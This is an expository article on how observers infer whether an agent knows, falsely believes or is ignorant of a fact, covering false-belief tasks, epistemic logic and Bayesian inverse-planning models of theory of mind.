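# Telling true belief, false belief and ignorance apart from an agent's behaviour

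## What an observer must tell apart, and why behaviour can mislead

An agent can know a fact, be wrong about it, or have no view on it. Philosophers call these *epistemic states*. People attribute them to one another constantly and mostly without effort, but it is much harder to determine rigorously, from the outside, which state an agent is in. Researchers study this problem in logic, in the psychology of children and animals, and more recently in work on artificial agents and language models. In the usual set-up, an *observer* attributes a state to an *agent*, and either can be an individual or a system. The observer can see a *hidden fact*, such as where an object now lies, that the agent may not have seen. Psychologists call the capacity to attribute mental states such as knowledge, belief and desire to others *theory of mind*.

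An observer has only the agent's behaviour and circumstances to go on, and agents in quite different states often do the same thing.

### One scene, five states

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look?

Sally will look in the basket because she has a *false belief*, which is a belief with a definite content (the marble is in the basket) that does not match the fact. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, describe this scene, with a chocolate in place of the marble, as the standard version of the test. It is a *change-of-location task*, in which an object moves while the agent is away and the observer must predict where the agent will search. Sally could be wrong about the marble's location in countless ways, so an observer who attributes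 a false belief to her has to identify where she thinks it is.

Now suppose Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble. She *knows* that it is in the box, because her belief is true and not by luck. Experimenters usually count an agent as knowing when it had *perceptual access* to all the relevant events, meaning that it saw, heard or otherwise perceived them. Knowing is a *factive* state, which means that an agent can know only what is true. Nagel (2017), in *Factive and non-factive mental state attribution*, illustrates this with two sentences. "Alice thinks that she is late, but she is wrong" makes sense, while "Bob knows that he is late, but he is not late" sounds contradictory.

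In another version, Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, plays with it, and puts it back. Sally returns believing that the marble is in the basket, and it is. But she would believe the same thing if Anne had put it in the box instead. Her belief is an *accidentally true belief*, true only by luck, like that of Plato's ignorant person who happens to judge correctly which road leads to Larisa. On Nagel's account, Sally stopped knowing where the marble was when it left the basket, and putting it back unseen did not restore her knowledge. Her belief never changed, so her behaviour on her return cannot reveal whether Anne moved the marble.

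*Ignorance* is the lack of any settled belief about which possibility holds. Sally is ignorant if she knows a marble is in one of the containers but was out of the room both when Anne put it in the basket and when Anne moved it to the box. *Unawareness* is not considering the possibilities at all, as when nobody ever told Sally about a marble. Sally will search for the marble or ask about it if she is ignorant of where it is. If she is unaware of it, she will do neither, and would open the basket only for some other reason.

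So far, belief has been treated as something an agent either has or lacks, but it also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. If Sally gives the basket and the box 0.5 each, she is ignorant. If she gives the basket 0.99 and the marble is in the box, she has a false belief. At 0.7 she is somewhere in between, and there is no obvious threshold. *False confidence* is high credence in something false. Sally's first search is a poor measure of it, since she would go to the basket at a credence of 0.51 just as she would at 0.99. Whether she makes an easy check first is a better measure. Suppose Anne is standing by the door and would answer a question truthfully. By Sally's own estimate, asking would save her a wasted trip almost half the time at 0.51, and one time in a hundred at 0.99. If Sally minds wasted trips and still walks past Anne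 without asking, her credence is probably high, which is the simplest case of inferring a credence from an action.

### Why false belief became the standard test

The experimental literature starts with Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They called it a theory because mental states are not directly observable and an individual can use them to predict what others will do. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on a single problem. Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood the tapes by attributing to the actor a purpose and knowledge of how to achieve it.

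However, Sarah could also see the bananas and may well have known how to get them, so she could have chosen the photograph that showed what she herself would do. Premack and Woodruff called this possibility the empathy view and tested it by changing the actor. Sarah picked good outcomes for a trainer she liked and mostly picked mishaps for a man she did not like. Her choices therefore depended on who the actor was, which counts against simple empathy, but they reflect whom she liked and are little evidence of what she thought either man believed. In a more relevant test, a young child and an adult faced the same six tasks, and Sarah chose the correct solution five times out of six for each. Premack and Woodruff acknowledged that this result was uninformative, because children of that age can do all six tasks.

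Three philosophers replied in the same journal that year: Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, and Gilbert Harman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) credits all three with the argument that shaped the field. If the observer and the agent share the same view of the world, the observer can predict the agent from its own view, so the prediction is no evidence that it attributed anything to the agent. In Bloom and German's version, an animal that knows where the food is may expect a hungry companion to go there simply because the food is there. A prediction based on the agent's belief differs from one based on the facts only when that belief is false.

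Dennett's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, has essentially the same structure as the Sally scene. An experimenter opens a locker of bananas with a key and leaves the key in Box A. A second person, "Sneaky Pete", moves it to Box B while the chimpanzee watches. If the chimpanzee attributes beliefs, it should expect the returning experimenter to look in Box A. Getting a chimpanzee to reveal that expectation was hard. Children can say what they expect, and in 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner based a study of children on the idea.

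Bennett also proposed changing things while the agent is not looking, for example by letting Sarah see someone turn a key behind the actor's back, but his argument for doing so was somewhat different. He argued that with enough such variations, a chimpanzee that predicted the actor purely from patterns of behaviour would need very complicated inferences, whereas one that attributed beliefs would need only simple ones. The difference matters because when an agent's belief doesn't match the facts, an observer can't correctly predict the agent from the observer's own view, but could still use other shortcuts.

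### What one choice can show

Suppose there are N containers. The *true place* is where the marble is now, and the *old place* is where it was before Anne moved it. If Sally wants the marble and always searches the container she means to, the chances that she searches each place first are as follows.

| Sally's state | What happened | True place | Old place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | Sally watched Anne move the marble | 1 | 0 |
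| False belief | Anne moved the marble while Sally was out | 0 | 1 |
| Ignorance | Sally saw neither the hiding nor the move | 1/N | 1/N |
| Accidentally true belief | Anne took the marble out and put it back while Sally was out | 1 | 1 (the same place) |
| Unawareness | Sally never learned of the marble | no search | no search |

Sally's behaviour clearly distinguishes knowledge from false belief, but it can't distinguish knowledge from accidentally true belief. Both send her straight to the marble, however many containers there are and however often the scene is repeated. To tell them apart, an observer has to look at how Sally came by her belief. Premack and Woodruff proposed a test for the related problem of telling knowing from guessing. A judge identifies faces after either a long look or a glimpse too brief to be useful, and the chimpanzee sorts only the trials on which the judge was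 right, so it can't sort them by success. They planned to combine this with quite different examples (marbles drawn from clear and opaque urns, hesitant and practised rats) so that the chimpanzee couldn't rely on the length of the look either.

Accidentally true belief and false belief also produce the same choice, the basket. An observer who can see the marble can easily tell them apart, but one who sees only Sally walking to the basket will have trouble. Ignorance can lead to the same choice as any belief, because a guess can land anywhere. Sally may find the marble at once by luck, or go to its old place without any belief about where it is.

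The table assumes that Sally wants to find the marble. Bennett insisted that we can infer what an animal thinks from its actions only if we assume something about what it wants, and vice versa. If the marble were replaced with a spider that Sally wanted to avoid when opening one of the two containers, every prediction would flip. A Sally who opens the box therefore either knows that the marble is in it or wrongly believes that the spider is in the other container.

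Real agents slip as well. Say that a mistaken Sally goes to the old place with probability 0.9. An ignorant Sally goes there with probability 1/N. One search at the old place then favours false belief over ignorance by 0.9 ÷ (1/N), or 0.9N to 1. That is 1.8 to 1 with two containers and 2.7 to 1 with three. Statisticians call such a figure a likelihood ratio: the observer multiplies the odds it started with by the ratio to get its new odds. Ratios from independent choices multiply together, so five searches, all at the old place, give

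- 1.8⁵ ≈ 19 to 1 with two containers
- 2.7⁵ ≈ 143 to 1 with three.

An observer who started at even odds would end up about 95% sure of false belief with two containers and more than 99% sure with three. If one of the five searches goes elsewhere, the ratios drop to about 2 with two containers and 8 with three. The choices also have to be independent. Sally learns something from finding the basket empty, so each of the five searches has to come from a fresh scene. Evidence for false belief over knowledge builds much faster. If a Sally who knows the new location still searches the wrong place one time in ten, a single search at the old place favours false belief over knowledge by 9 to 1 with two containers.

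The 1/N in this calculation assumes that ignorant agents guess evenly, and they may not. If ignorant Sallys like baskets and go there 70% of the time, each search at the basket favours false belief over ignorance by only about 1.3 to 1, and five searches by about 3.5 to 1. Adding a third container does not help if the preference for baskets persists. A *control condition*, a matched version of the test in which the agent is ignorant or has a true belief, lets the experimenter measure how often ignorant agents choose the basket and use that rate instead of 1/N.

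More options are not always better, because they make it more informative when an agent picks one particular place but less informative when it misses that place. Premack and Woodruff described an experiment in which a chimpanzee gets advice from a liar, who saw which container received the bait, and from a well-meaning fool, who did not. The liar always points to a wrong container. With two containers, a fool who guesses will be wrong five times running only one time in 32, so five wrong answers in a row are strong evidence that the adviser is the liar. Premack and Woodruff used 100 containers, with which the fool is wrong five times running about 95% of the time, so the same run of bad advice barely helps to tell the two apart. They chose this design so that the chimpanzee's only good ground for resenting the liar more than the fool would be who had been present at the baiting.

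### The agent's state and the observer's method

So far the question has been what state Sally is in. Most experiments test the observer instead, to find out whether the observer represents Sally's state or reaches the right prediction by a shortcut. These two questions are easy to confuse because the same scene is used for both.

A child who says that Sally will look in the basket may be attributing a false belief to her, or may be using a cruder idea, that people who miss something get it wrong. With two containers, both lead to the same answer, because only one container is wrong. With three, there are two wrong containers, and the cruder idea gives no reason to prefer the basket. The version in which Sally's belief is accidentally true is a stronger test, because the cruder idea implies that she will fail to find the marble, while attributing a belief to her implies that she will find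 it. Nagel describes a 2008 study by Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello that used both safeguards. It had three containers for the best food, and while a screen blocked a competitor's view, the experimenter either moved the food to another container or lifted it and put it back.

Even this does not rule out other shortcuts. "Agents return to where they last saw the object" is a *behaviour rule*, a link from observable cues to actions that mentions no mental state. It predicts that Sally will go to the box if she watched the move and to the basket if she did not, whether or not the marble has been moved back there. If she never saw the marble, it predicts no particular place. The rule therefore reproduces the whole table, which is why sceptics about theory of mind in apes and monkeys have relied on rules of this kind.

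An observer may also rely on something between a behaviour rule and a full grasp of belief. Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, ask what an observer could represent that would let it track others' beliefs, including false ones, without representing them as beliefs. They argue that such a minimal theory of mind could explain success on many false-belief tasks, though only within limits. If they are right, an observer could pass the Sally scene without any concept of belief, so the cases worth testing are those where a minimal theory should fail.

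## Knowledge, false belief and ignorance in epistemic logic

Plain words are enough to describe one agent and one marble, but they get unwieldy when an observer also has to work out what follows from Sally's state, or what Anne thinks Sally thinks. *Epistemic logic* is the branch of logic that handles such reasoning. Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief* is its founding text. Most later work builds on Hintikka's basic idea, which is to describe an agent's beliefs by listing the ways the agent thinks the world might be.

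### Sally in two worlds

A *possible world* is a description of how things might be, complete in every respect that matters to the problem. For one marble and two containers, the basket world and the box world are enough. Arrows between worlds represent Sally's beliefs. An arrow from one world to another means that if the first were the actual world, Sally would consider the second possible. Logicians call the full set of her arrows her *accessibility relation*, and each agent has its own. Sally *believes* a statement at a world if the statement holds in every world her arrows lead to from there.

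Here p stands for "the marble is in the basket", Bp for "Sally believes p" and Kp for "Sally knows p". The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if ... then". Anne has moved the marble, so the box world is the actual one.

| Sally's state | Sally's arrows from the box world | Formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | to the box world only | K¬p |
| False belief | to the basket world only | Bp ∧ ¬p |
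| Ignorance | to both worlds | ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p |

In the false-belief model no arrow leads back to the actual world, because the mistaken Sally has ruled out the way things really are.

The usual formula for ignorance, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, also covers false belief. The mistaken Sally does not know p, because p is false, and she does not know ¬p, because she believes p. An observer needs ¬Bp ∧ ¬B¬p to pick out only the Sally with no settled belief.

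Accidentally true belief causes a different problem. If Anne took the marble out and put it back, the basket world is actual and Sally's only arrow loops back to it, just as it would if she knew where the marble was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) describes a remedy, which is to give each agent one set of arrows for belief and another for knowledge. Sally's belief arrow then leads only to the basket world, while one of her knowledge arrows still leads to the box world. But the modeller has to decide to draw that extra arrow, because nothing in the logic determines when a true belief is too lucky to be knowledge.

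### The standard axioms

Different views about knowledge and belief correspond to different restrictions on the arrows. The table gives the five principles that matter here, each in its most familiar form, though each can apply to either K or B.

| Principle | Formula | What the arrows must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure (K) | K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq) | nothing: it always holds |
| Truth (T) | Kp → p | every world has an arrow to itself |
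| Consistency (D) | Bp → ¬B¬p | every world has at least one arrow out |
| Positive introspection (4) | Kp → KKp | wherever two arrows lead in turn, one arrow leads directly |
| Negative introspection (5) | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | any two worlds reached from the same world have arrows to each other |

*S5*, the most common logic of knowledge, combines closure, truth and both kinds of introspection. Its arrows sort the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. *KD45*, the most common logic of belief, keeps the other principles but replaces truth with consistency, so an agent may believe something false but not both a statement and its negation. When Sally is mistaken, her arrows run from the box world to the basket world and from the basket world to itself, which satisfies KD45 but not S5.

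### How plausible principles make error impossible

Two principles connecting knowledge and belief seem harmless. The first is that knowledge implies belief, Kp → Bp. The second, due to Wolfgang Lenzen, is that believing something implies believing that one knows it, Bp → BKp. For example, Sally believes she knows that her marble is in the basket, rather than just thinking it likely.

Together with S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, these principles rule out false belief. Halpern's *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) credits the argument to Lenzen. It applies to Sally as follows.

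1. Suppose Sally has a false belief: Bp ∧ ¬p.
2. She believes that she knows it, so BKp.
3. Since p is false and knowledge is factive, she does not in fact know it, so ¬Kp.
4. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know it, so K¬Kp.
5. Knowledge implies belief, so B¬Kp.
6. Sally now believes both Kp and ¬Kp, which consistency forbids.

The argument uses the falsity of p only to derive ¬Kp in step 3. Any belief that is not knowledge leads to the same contradiction, so Bp → Kp, and every belief becomes knowledge, including lucky ones. The argument uses only the consistency principle of KD45, so weakening the introspection principles for belief would not block it.

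According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated the collapse in 1986, and Wiebe van der Hoek showed in 1993 that giving up any one of the four principles (negative introspection for knowledge, consistency for belief, and the two connecting principles) avoids it. The options are not equally attractive. Without consistency, Sally could believe contradictions. Without Bp → BKp, steps 3 to 6 still apply to any agent that believes it knows p, so Sally could be wrong about the marble only if she did not think she knew where it was. Wiśniewski (2025) calls this result, BKp → p, the "Doxastic Arrogance Paradox". Halpern's proposal restricts Kp → Bp to statements that do not mention knowledge or belief. That blocks step 5, but it also means Sally could know that she does not know where the marble is without believing that she does not know.

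The standard repair is to drop negative introspection for knowledge, as Robert Stalnaker did in 2006. Negative introspection is the natural principle to reject because Sally, when mistaken, cannot tell that she does not know. Stalnaker kept truth and positive introspection for knowledge, along with both connecting principles, and otherwise required only that agents know what they do and do not believe. Belief then still obeys KD45, and Bp is equivalent to ¬K¬Kp, which means that Sally believes p exactly when, for all she knows, she knows it.

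In the two-world model, the repair is a one-way knowledge arrow from the box world to the basket world, which S5 forbids because it requires arrows to be symmetric. From the box world, Sally's knowledge arrows lead to both worlds, since she cannot rule out that the marble is still in the basket. From the basket world, her only knowledge arrow leads back to the basket world itself, because if the marble had not been moved, she would know where it was.

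### An agent that cannot doubt a belief

Even after this repair, KD45 leaves Sally oddly sure of herself. She always believes that if she believes something, it is true, so B(Bp → p) holds for every p. This follows from negative introspection, which requires any two worlds reached from the same world to have arrows to each other. The requirement also applies when the two are the same world, so every world she considers possible has an arrow to itself, and p is true at any such world where she believes p.

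A Sally like this can be wrong but can never suspect that a particular belief is wrong. She would have no reason to ask Anne where the marble is before walking to the basket. KD45 belief is therefore closer to certainty than to everyday belief, and Halpern describes the agent as certain of p.

An agent can still believe that at least one of her beliefs is false, even though she cannot identify which one. Steinsvold (2020) formalised this belief, called "epistemic modesty", and gave two kinds of model in which it holds alongside all of KD45. Expressing it requires a quantifier over propositions, "there is some p such that I believe p and p is false", which ordinary epistemic logic lacks. Dekker (2024), in *KD45 with Propositional Quantifiers*, supplied axioms that are complete for both kinds of model.

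### Ignorance and error as basic notions

Logicians usually define ignorance and false belief in terms of K and B, as above. Some have instead taken ignorance or error as the basic notion and asked how much an observer could express with that alone. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) sets out several of these operators side by side. The four below are applied to Sally when the marble is in the box. The example now also assumes that Sally cannot tell whether it is raining outside, so each of the two original worlds has a wet and a dry version.

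| Operator | True of Sally when | Knowing Sally | Mistaken Sally | Ignorant Sally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance whether | she considers both places possible | no | no | yes |
| Unknown truth | the marble is in the box and she considers the basket possible | no | yes | yes |
| Being wrong | the marble is not in the basket and she considers only the basket possible | no | yes | no |
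| Factive ignorance | the marble is in the box and in every *other* world she considers possible it is not | no | yes | no |

Van der Hoek and Alessio Lomuscio introduced ignorance whether as a basic operator in 2004. It is not factive, and it treats p and ¬p alike, so if Sally is ignorant whether the marble is in the basket, she is also ignorant whether it is not. The operator shows whether the worlds her arrows reach disagree about p, but not which value p has when they agree. In the original two-world scene, no formula built from it can distinguish the Sally who knows from the Sally who is wrong.

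Steinsvold's *Being Wrong* (2011) did the reverse, with an operator W for believing something false. W is never true of an agent that considers the actual world possible, so it can't distinguish the knowing Sally from the ignorant one. Belief is not definable from W, though Fan's *Logics of False Belief and Radical Ignorance* (2024) shows that it is "almost definable". For example, if Sally wrongly believes that the marble is in the basket, then the statement "the marble is in the basket and it is raining" is false, and she is wrong about it exactly when she believes that it is raining. Given a single known error, W can therefore express all her other beliefs, including the true ones. Fan used this connection to axiomatise false belief for agents with positive introspection, a problem that Steinsvold had left open.

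Kubyshkina and Petrolo introduced factive ignorance in *A logic for factive ignorance* (2019). They objected to equating ignorance with not knowing. Someone who knows that Brasilia is the capital of Brazil does not know that it isn't, but it would be strange to call that person ignorant of this falsehood. Their operator therefore applies only to truths. It is also much narrower than not knowing whether a proposition is true, because it requires the proposition, though true, to be false in every other world the agent considers possible. For this reason, they later renamed it "disbelieving ignorance". Their later example is a woman who believes that her brother is in Rome when he is not.

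However, the condition can give wrong answers because it checks only "every other" world. Without the rain, the knowing Sally considers only the actual world possible. The condition then holds trivially, so the operator counts her as ignorant of what she knows. The condition also holds for the ignorant Sally, because the only other world has the marble in the basket. Adding uncertainty about the weather restores the right answers, but that uncertainty should not affect whether Sally is wrong about a marble. W avoids this problem because it takes the actual world into account.

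*Logics of Ignorance and Being Wrong* (Gilbert, Kubyshkina and colleagues, 2021) corrected errors in the original axioms for factive ignorance and connected the operator to Steinsvold's. The two operators obey the same general laws, but in a particular case one can be true of Sally while the other is false. The most useful pair for telling her states apart is ignorance whether and being wrong. If she knows, both are false. If she is ignorant, only the first is true, and if she is mistaken, only the second is.

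### Updating beliefs after an unseen event

The models so far each describe a single moment. *Dynamic epistemic logic* adds a way to compute the next model when something happens that some agents see and others miss. In *Seeing is Believing*, Bolander used it to formalise the Sally scene, aiming to let artificial agents do the reasoning.

Before Anne moves the marble, there is a single world, with the marble in the basket, and both agents have a loop there. An *event model* represents the move the same way, with events in place of worlds. It contains two events, "the marble goes from the basket to the box", which actually occurs, and "nothing happens". Anne's arrow from the move loops back to it, because she knows what she is doing, while Sally's leads to "nothing happens". Both agents have loops at "nothing happens".

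The update then has three steps.

1. Pair every old world with every event that could occur in it. Here that gives two new worlds: basket-plus-move and basket-plus-nothing.
2. Apply the event's effects. In the first new world the marble is now in the box, and in the second it is still in the basket.
3. Draw an agent's arrow between two new worlds only if the agent had an arrow between the old worlds and also between the events.

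In the actual world, the marble is in the box. Anne's arrow from this world leads back to it, while Sally's leads to the world where the marble is in the basket. This is the same false-belief model as earlier, now computed from the story.

But Bolander noticed that the same event model gives Sally a false belief even if she stays in the room and watches, because her failure to notice is built into the description of the move. He therefore made the arrows conditional. The models include facts of the form "Sally sees Anne", and Sally's arrow from the move loops back to it if she sees Anne and leads to "nothing happens" if she does not. Leaving and re-entering the room change these facts. The step "Anne transfers the marble to the box" now has the same translation whoever is watching, which matters if a machine is to turn an ordinary telling of the story into its formal version without human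 ingenuity.

In effect, the rule says that anyone who sees an agent do something comes to believe that it happened. For Sally alone, the calculation gives the same answer as the behaviour rule that agents return to where they last saw the object. The extra formalism is more useful in a second scene. John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, then peeks in through the window without Mary noticing. Mary moves the chocolate to a box. The problem is to work out where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is.

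Just before the move, the model has two worlds, both with the chocolate in the drawer. John sees Mary in the actual world but not in the one Mary considers possible. After the update, John's arrow from the actual world leads back to it, so he correctly believes that the chocolate is in the box. Mary's arrow leads to a world where the chocolate is in the box but John is not watching, and from there John's arrow leads to a world where it is still in the drawer. So Mary believes that John believes it is in the drawer. Bolander proved that no ordinary event model with only two events can produce this result from the same starting point, while the conditional one can. An observer relying on behaviour rules would need a further rule about how Mary applies those rules to John.

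The logic can also describe the observer. A child who passes the Sally test believes that the marble is not in the basket and that Sally believes it is. Bolander shows that an observer who assumes that others share all its beliefs cannot hold both of these, because it would have to think that Sally believes both that the marble is in the basket and that it isn't. Dennett and Bennett had this kind of observer in mind, one who predicts others from its own view. Bolander adds that a child who wrongly believes that the marble is in the basket would also give the right answer, so experimenters often ask where the marble really is as well.

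*Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a later project that ran such a system on a humanoid robot. Neural networks turned the robot's sensor readings into descriptions of actions, and the robot passed a fairly general class of false-belief tasks with human agents. This observer certainly represents beliefs, because its designers built the representations in.

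Bolander's formalisation does not separate knowledge from accidentally true belief. Suppose that Anne moves the marble to the box and back again while Sally is out. The two updates give two worlds, both with the marble in the basket, and no formula in the language distinguishes the result from a story in which Anne never touched it. For convenience, Bolander uses "knows" for any true belief. The framework also leaves out lies and corrections. If Anne announces to the mistaken Sally that the marble is in the box, the usual update deletes the only world that Sally considers possible. Sally then has no arrows left, so she believes every statement. Logicians let her revise her beliefs sensibly by ranking the worlds by plausibility, so that when an announcement rules out the worlds she finds most plausible, she can turn to the next most plausible.

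### What the models leave out

All of these agents reason perfectly. If q holds in every world where p does, an agent who believes p automatically believes q, however hard the proof. This problem is called *logical omniscience*. It also affects an observer who uses Dennett's method for attributing beliefs, which starts by treating the agent as rational and asking what it ought to believe. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, objects that this method attributes far too many beliefs, because it predicts that any first-year student who wants to answer correctly will do very well in a logic exam. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind*, doubt for similar reasons that standard epistemic logic can model how real agents, who make mistakes, reason about one another.

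The arrows also don't represent degrees of belief. If Sally gives the basket a credence of 0.99, she still considers the box possible, so strictly speaking she has arrows to both worlds and counts as ignorant. The modeller can delete the arrow to the box world, but then the model doesn't distinguish her from a Sally who is certain. Probabilistic models avoid this choice by giving each world a weight.

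Possible-worlds models handle unawareness worst. If Sally has never heard of the marble, the obvious model gives her arrows to both worlds, the same as for ignorance. Negative introspection then implies that she knows that she does not know where the marble is, although she has never thought about it. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's *awareness logic*, from the 1980s, adds a list of the sentences that each agent is aware of. An agent's *implicit* beliefs are whatever holds in all the worlds it considers possible, and its *explicit* beliefs are the implicit beliefs on the list. Sally's list has no sentence about the marble, so she has no explicit belief about where it is or about her own ignorance of where it is. The list also reduces the problem of logical omniscience, since an agent need not be aware of everything that follows from its beliefs.

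The list can contain anything, however. An agent may be aware of "p and q" but not of "q and p", and Fagin and Halpern defended this by arguing that people and programs are sensitive to order. Jago replies that whatever principle decides what goes on the list could define belief directly, without first assuming a perfect reasoner. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) offer a more orderly alternative, which assigns each statement a topic and records which topics the agent grasps. In an example they adapt from Stalnaker, William III of England could consider whether England would avoid war with France, but not whether it would avoid nuclear war. "P and q" has the same topic as "q and p", so the order no longer matters. But their operator counts an agent as ignorant whether p if it either does not grasp the topic or considers both answers possible. To tell unawareness from ordinary ignorance, an observer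 still has to check which of the two applies.

None of these models represents what Sally wants or does. The modeller starts from what she saw, or from an assumed state, and derives what else she believes. To infer her beliefs from her walk to the basket, an observer needs the assumption about her wants that Bennett insisted on, and another about how agents act on their beliefs.

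## Inferring beliefs and confidence from actions

Given assumptions about what Sally wants and how she acts, an observer can use Bayes' rule to infer her beliefs from her actions. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each belief state before Sally acts. It multiplies each prior by a *likelihood*, the probability that an agent in that state would do what Sally did, then rescales the products to add up to 1, which gives the *posterior* probabilities.

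### One walk, three possible states

Suppose there are three boxes. The marble starts in box 1, and Anne moves it to box 3 while Sally is out. The observer does not know what Sally has seen or heard. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to knowledge (someone told her about the move), 0.3 to false belief (she saw the marble go into box 1 and has heard nothing since) and 0.2 to ignorance (she knows only that one of the boxes contains a marble). Sally wants the marble, and she goes to box 1.

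Suppose Sally chooses among three boxes. If she has a settled belief, she goes to the box she has in mind nine times in ten and mistakenly goes to one of the other two the rest of the time. If she is ignorant, she is equally likely to choose any of the three.

| | Knowledge | False belief | Ignorance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of going to box 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1/3 |
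| Prior × likelihood | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.067 |
| Posterior | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Knowledge was the most probable state before Sally moved, but after a single walk, false belief is the most probable. If she had gone to box 3 instead, the probability of knowledge would have risen to 0.85. If she had gone to box 2, where neither a knowing nor a mistaken Sally has any reason to go, ignorance would have been the most probable state, at about 0.63.

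These figures depend on how often agents slip. If slips were three times as common, Sally would go to box 1 with probability 0.7 when she had a false belief and 0.15 when she knew the truth. The posterior probability of false belief would then be only 0.60.

### Inverse planning

In that calculation the 0.9 and the 0.05 were simply made up. *Inverse planning* gets such numbers from a model of how an agent chooses. Planning goes from beliefs and desires to actions, and the observer runs the process backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand one another's actions. But the early models assumed that the agent could see the whole scene, so they had no room for false beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human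 mentalizing*, removed that assumption. They called their model a Bayesian theory of mind. For a single action, its formula is

Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is what the observer wants to work out: how probable a combination of beliefs B, desires D, percepts P and situation S is, given the action A. B covers both the agent's initial belief B₀ and its belief B₁ after looking around. Reading the right side from the end:

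- Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior over initial beliefs, desires and situations.
- Pr(P | S) is what the agent would see in that situation. In the model it can see in every direction until a wall gets in the way.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is how the agent updates its belief on what it sees, which it does by Bayes' rule.
- Pr(A | B₁, D) is how likely the agent is to choose that action, given what it now believes and wants.

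The last term supplies the probabilities that were made up in the Sally example. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), and each step it takes slightly reduces its utility. At β = 0 it moves at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. The Sally who knew the location was 18 times as likely to go to the right box as to either wrong one, which corresponds to a utility difference of about 2.9/β. The agent's beliefs are probability distributions over possible worlds.

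In the main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) serve the campus, which has only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had wrongly thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The model produced the same result. He would have stopped at the first truck if he had liked Korean food best, and at the second if he had liked Lebanese food best.

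For each of 73 animations of this kind, sixteen adults rated how much the agent liked each truck and how strongly he had initially believed that each possible truck, or none, was in the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew which carts he preferred and that his two favourites might be closed. When he looked north, then went to look west, then came back north to eat, most people inferred that his second choice was in the north and that his favourite was in the west but closed.

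Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent's beliefs always match the facts | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs the agent nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
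| Motion cues only, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion model associates moving towards a spot with wanting or expecting what might be there. It predicted belief judgements as well as the full model did, so those judgements alone do not show that people in the first experiment reasoned about beliefs rather than movements. Baker and colleagues reply that the motion model's predictions fall into two clusters, and that they had to fit its weights separately for each experiment, 10 in the first and 48 in the second. The model also did much worse in the experiment with carts. This is better evidence that people reason about the agent's mind, though participants in that experiment were judging where the carts were, not what the agent believed.

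All these scores measure agreement with human observers. The agents were animated shapes with no beliefs, so the experiments test a theory of how people attribute beliefs, not whether those attributions are accurate. The results also don't require that people carry out the full calculation in their heads. Exact planning of this kind is intractable in general, and observers with limited resources may well use a method that takes less computation.

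### From paths to sentences about belief

People often express judgements about beliefs in sentences, which can combine beliefs in ways that a rating scale can't. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) joins inverse planning to epistemic logic to handle such sentences. The agent is a player in a maze who wants one of four gems. Locked doors block the way to some gems, each door needs a key of the same colour, and some keys are inside closed boxes. The player knows what is in the boxes, but the observer does not. One hundred participants watched the player move and rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1".

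The model rates a statement in three steps.

1. A language model translates the sentence into a logical formula with a "believes" operator.
2. The program lists every combination of goal and box contents, and weights each one by how well it explains the player's moves so far.
3. The probability of the statement is the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations in which it is true.

In one maze the player picks up a red key, which is needed only to reach the circular gem. The player also needs a blue key to reach that gem, but walks straight past box 1. A player who believed box 1 held a blue key would have stopped for it, so people and the model both rate that belief as very unlikely.

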